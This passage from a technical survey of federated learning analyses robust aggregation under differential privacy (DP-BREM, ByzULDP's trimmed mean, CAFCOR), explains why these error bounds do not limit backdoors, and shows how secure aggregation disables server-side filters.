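More attackers multiply the effect of noise added by clients. If the server instead adds the noise after clipping, the noise and the attackers contribute separate terms under the square root.

Gu and colleagues tested four untargeted attacks on digits, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST (handwritten characters in 62 classes), with ε of 3 or 4. DP-BREM generally lost the least accuracy as the share of malicious clients rose. The version with client noise deteriorated sharply, and a noisy median did badly even without attackers. On FEMNIST at ε = 2, however, private training with ordinary clipping of records and clients was more accurate than DP-BREM.

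The best client threshold also depended on the attack. On FEMNIST with 20% of clients malicious, $S = 0.5$ gave 55% accuracy against an attack that stays close to honest updates and 6% against one that pushes hard in the opposite direction. At $S = 2$ the figures were 48% and 44%. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would probably prefer the looser threshold.

#### User-level privacy with a trimmed mean

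*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026; a different Xiang from the 2023 paper) gives an analysis that comes closer to user-level federated averaging. It assumes a trusted server, and its privacy guarantee covers all of an honest client's data over the whole training run. Unlike the analysis of DP-BREM, it allows clients to hold different kinds of data.

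They prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{k}{N}\,G^2 \;+\; \left(1+\frac{k}{N}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(N-k)^2}.$$

The error here is the squared length of the gradient remaining after training, which would be zero for a perfectly trained model. With 1,000 clients, making 250 of them malicious multiplies the privacy term by about 2.2. The other term does not depend on ε, and adding clients doesn't reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. The formula omits the number of records per client because, in the worst case, a client's records are all identical.

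ByzULDP replaces the plain average with a trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server sorts the clients' values, discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest, and averages the rest. This rule needs much less noise than a median. With 1,000 clients and $k = 250$, the server averages 500 values, so one honest client can move the result by at most 1/500 of its own change. The limit for a plain average is 1/1,000, so trimming only doubles the noise.

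Momentum on the client and on the server reduces random variation further. Server momentum in effect averages the noisy results over many rounds. Without this averaging, the proven error bound for general neural networks grows as training continues. For strongly convex losses, the method with momentum matches the lower bound on error, up to constants and a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. For other losses, the privacy term in the method's error bound still doesn't match the lower bound.

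Xiang and colleagues tested the method on images of digits and clothing with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious. Each client held only two of the ten classes. Under four untargeted attacks, the trimmed mean was the most accurate of the methods they compared at every finite ε. Of the four filters they tried in their own system, only the trimmed mean and a form of clipping, the two whose sensitivity falls as the number of clients grows, gave useful models.

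The comparison included CAFCOR, in which clients add correlated noise to give a user-level guarantee without a trusted server. Not trusting the server makes CAFCOR's error larger than ByzULDP's when there are attackers, at least in the proofs available so far. With 250 malicious clients out of 1,000 and a large model, the attackers multiply CAFCOR's privacy error by about 250 and ByzULDP's by 1.25, again ignoring constants.

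#### What these bounds mean for backdoors

These bounds concern the average loss on honest clients' data, which a backdoor on rare inputs hardly changes, so none of them limits backdoor success. If planes of one airline make up 0.1% of the honest images, a model that mislabels all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

A trimmed mean may still stop some backdoors. If only the attackers change the embedding of a rare word, and the server trims at least as many values from each end as there are attackers, trimming removes their change, much as the median did in Yoo and Kwak's tests. But trimming also removes what the model could learn from small groups of honest users. If the server trims 250 values from each end and only 100 of 1,000 honest users type a word, their updates could have almost no effect on its embedding.

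### What secure aggregation takes away

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates, which is not enough to run any of the filters in this section. Krum needs the distance between each pair of updates, FLAME needs the angles between them, DeepSight and FLShield need the individual models, and the trimmed mean needs a sorted list of the clients' values. Li and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation disables their six filters and most other backdoor defences.

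Secure aggregation also makes the coordinated disguise unnecessary. If nobody inspects individual updates, attackers can omit the noise, which gave nearly 100% success on digits when there was no filter. Secure aggregation does not weaken the backdoor, because the sum is the same as it would be without encryption.

The server cannot clip updates it cannot see, so a length limit needs compliant clients or length proofs. DP-BREM+, the second version of DP-BREM, uses a form of length proof. Each client clips the difference between its momentum and the previous global value, then splits the result into secret shares. The clients and the server jointly check the length of each result and exclude any that are too long.

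The clients also generate the privacy noise together, so that nobody knows or controls it. This gives the same record-level guarantee as the trusted server did, as long as most clients are honest. It also avoids the masking effect, since the individual updates contain no noise.

DP-BREM suits this arrangement because its defence is a length limit followed by a sum. Clipping under encryption would be much slower than checking a length, and filters that sort values or compare clients would need even more complicated encrypted calculations. Each client's work in DP-BREM+ grows with the number of clients multiplied by the number of malicious clients the system must tolerate, so it is better suited to a group of hospitals than to millions of phones. Gu and colleagues did not run the cryptographic version in their accuracy tests because its results would match the basic version's.
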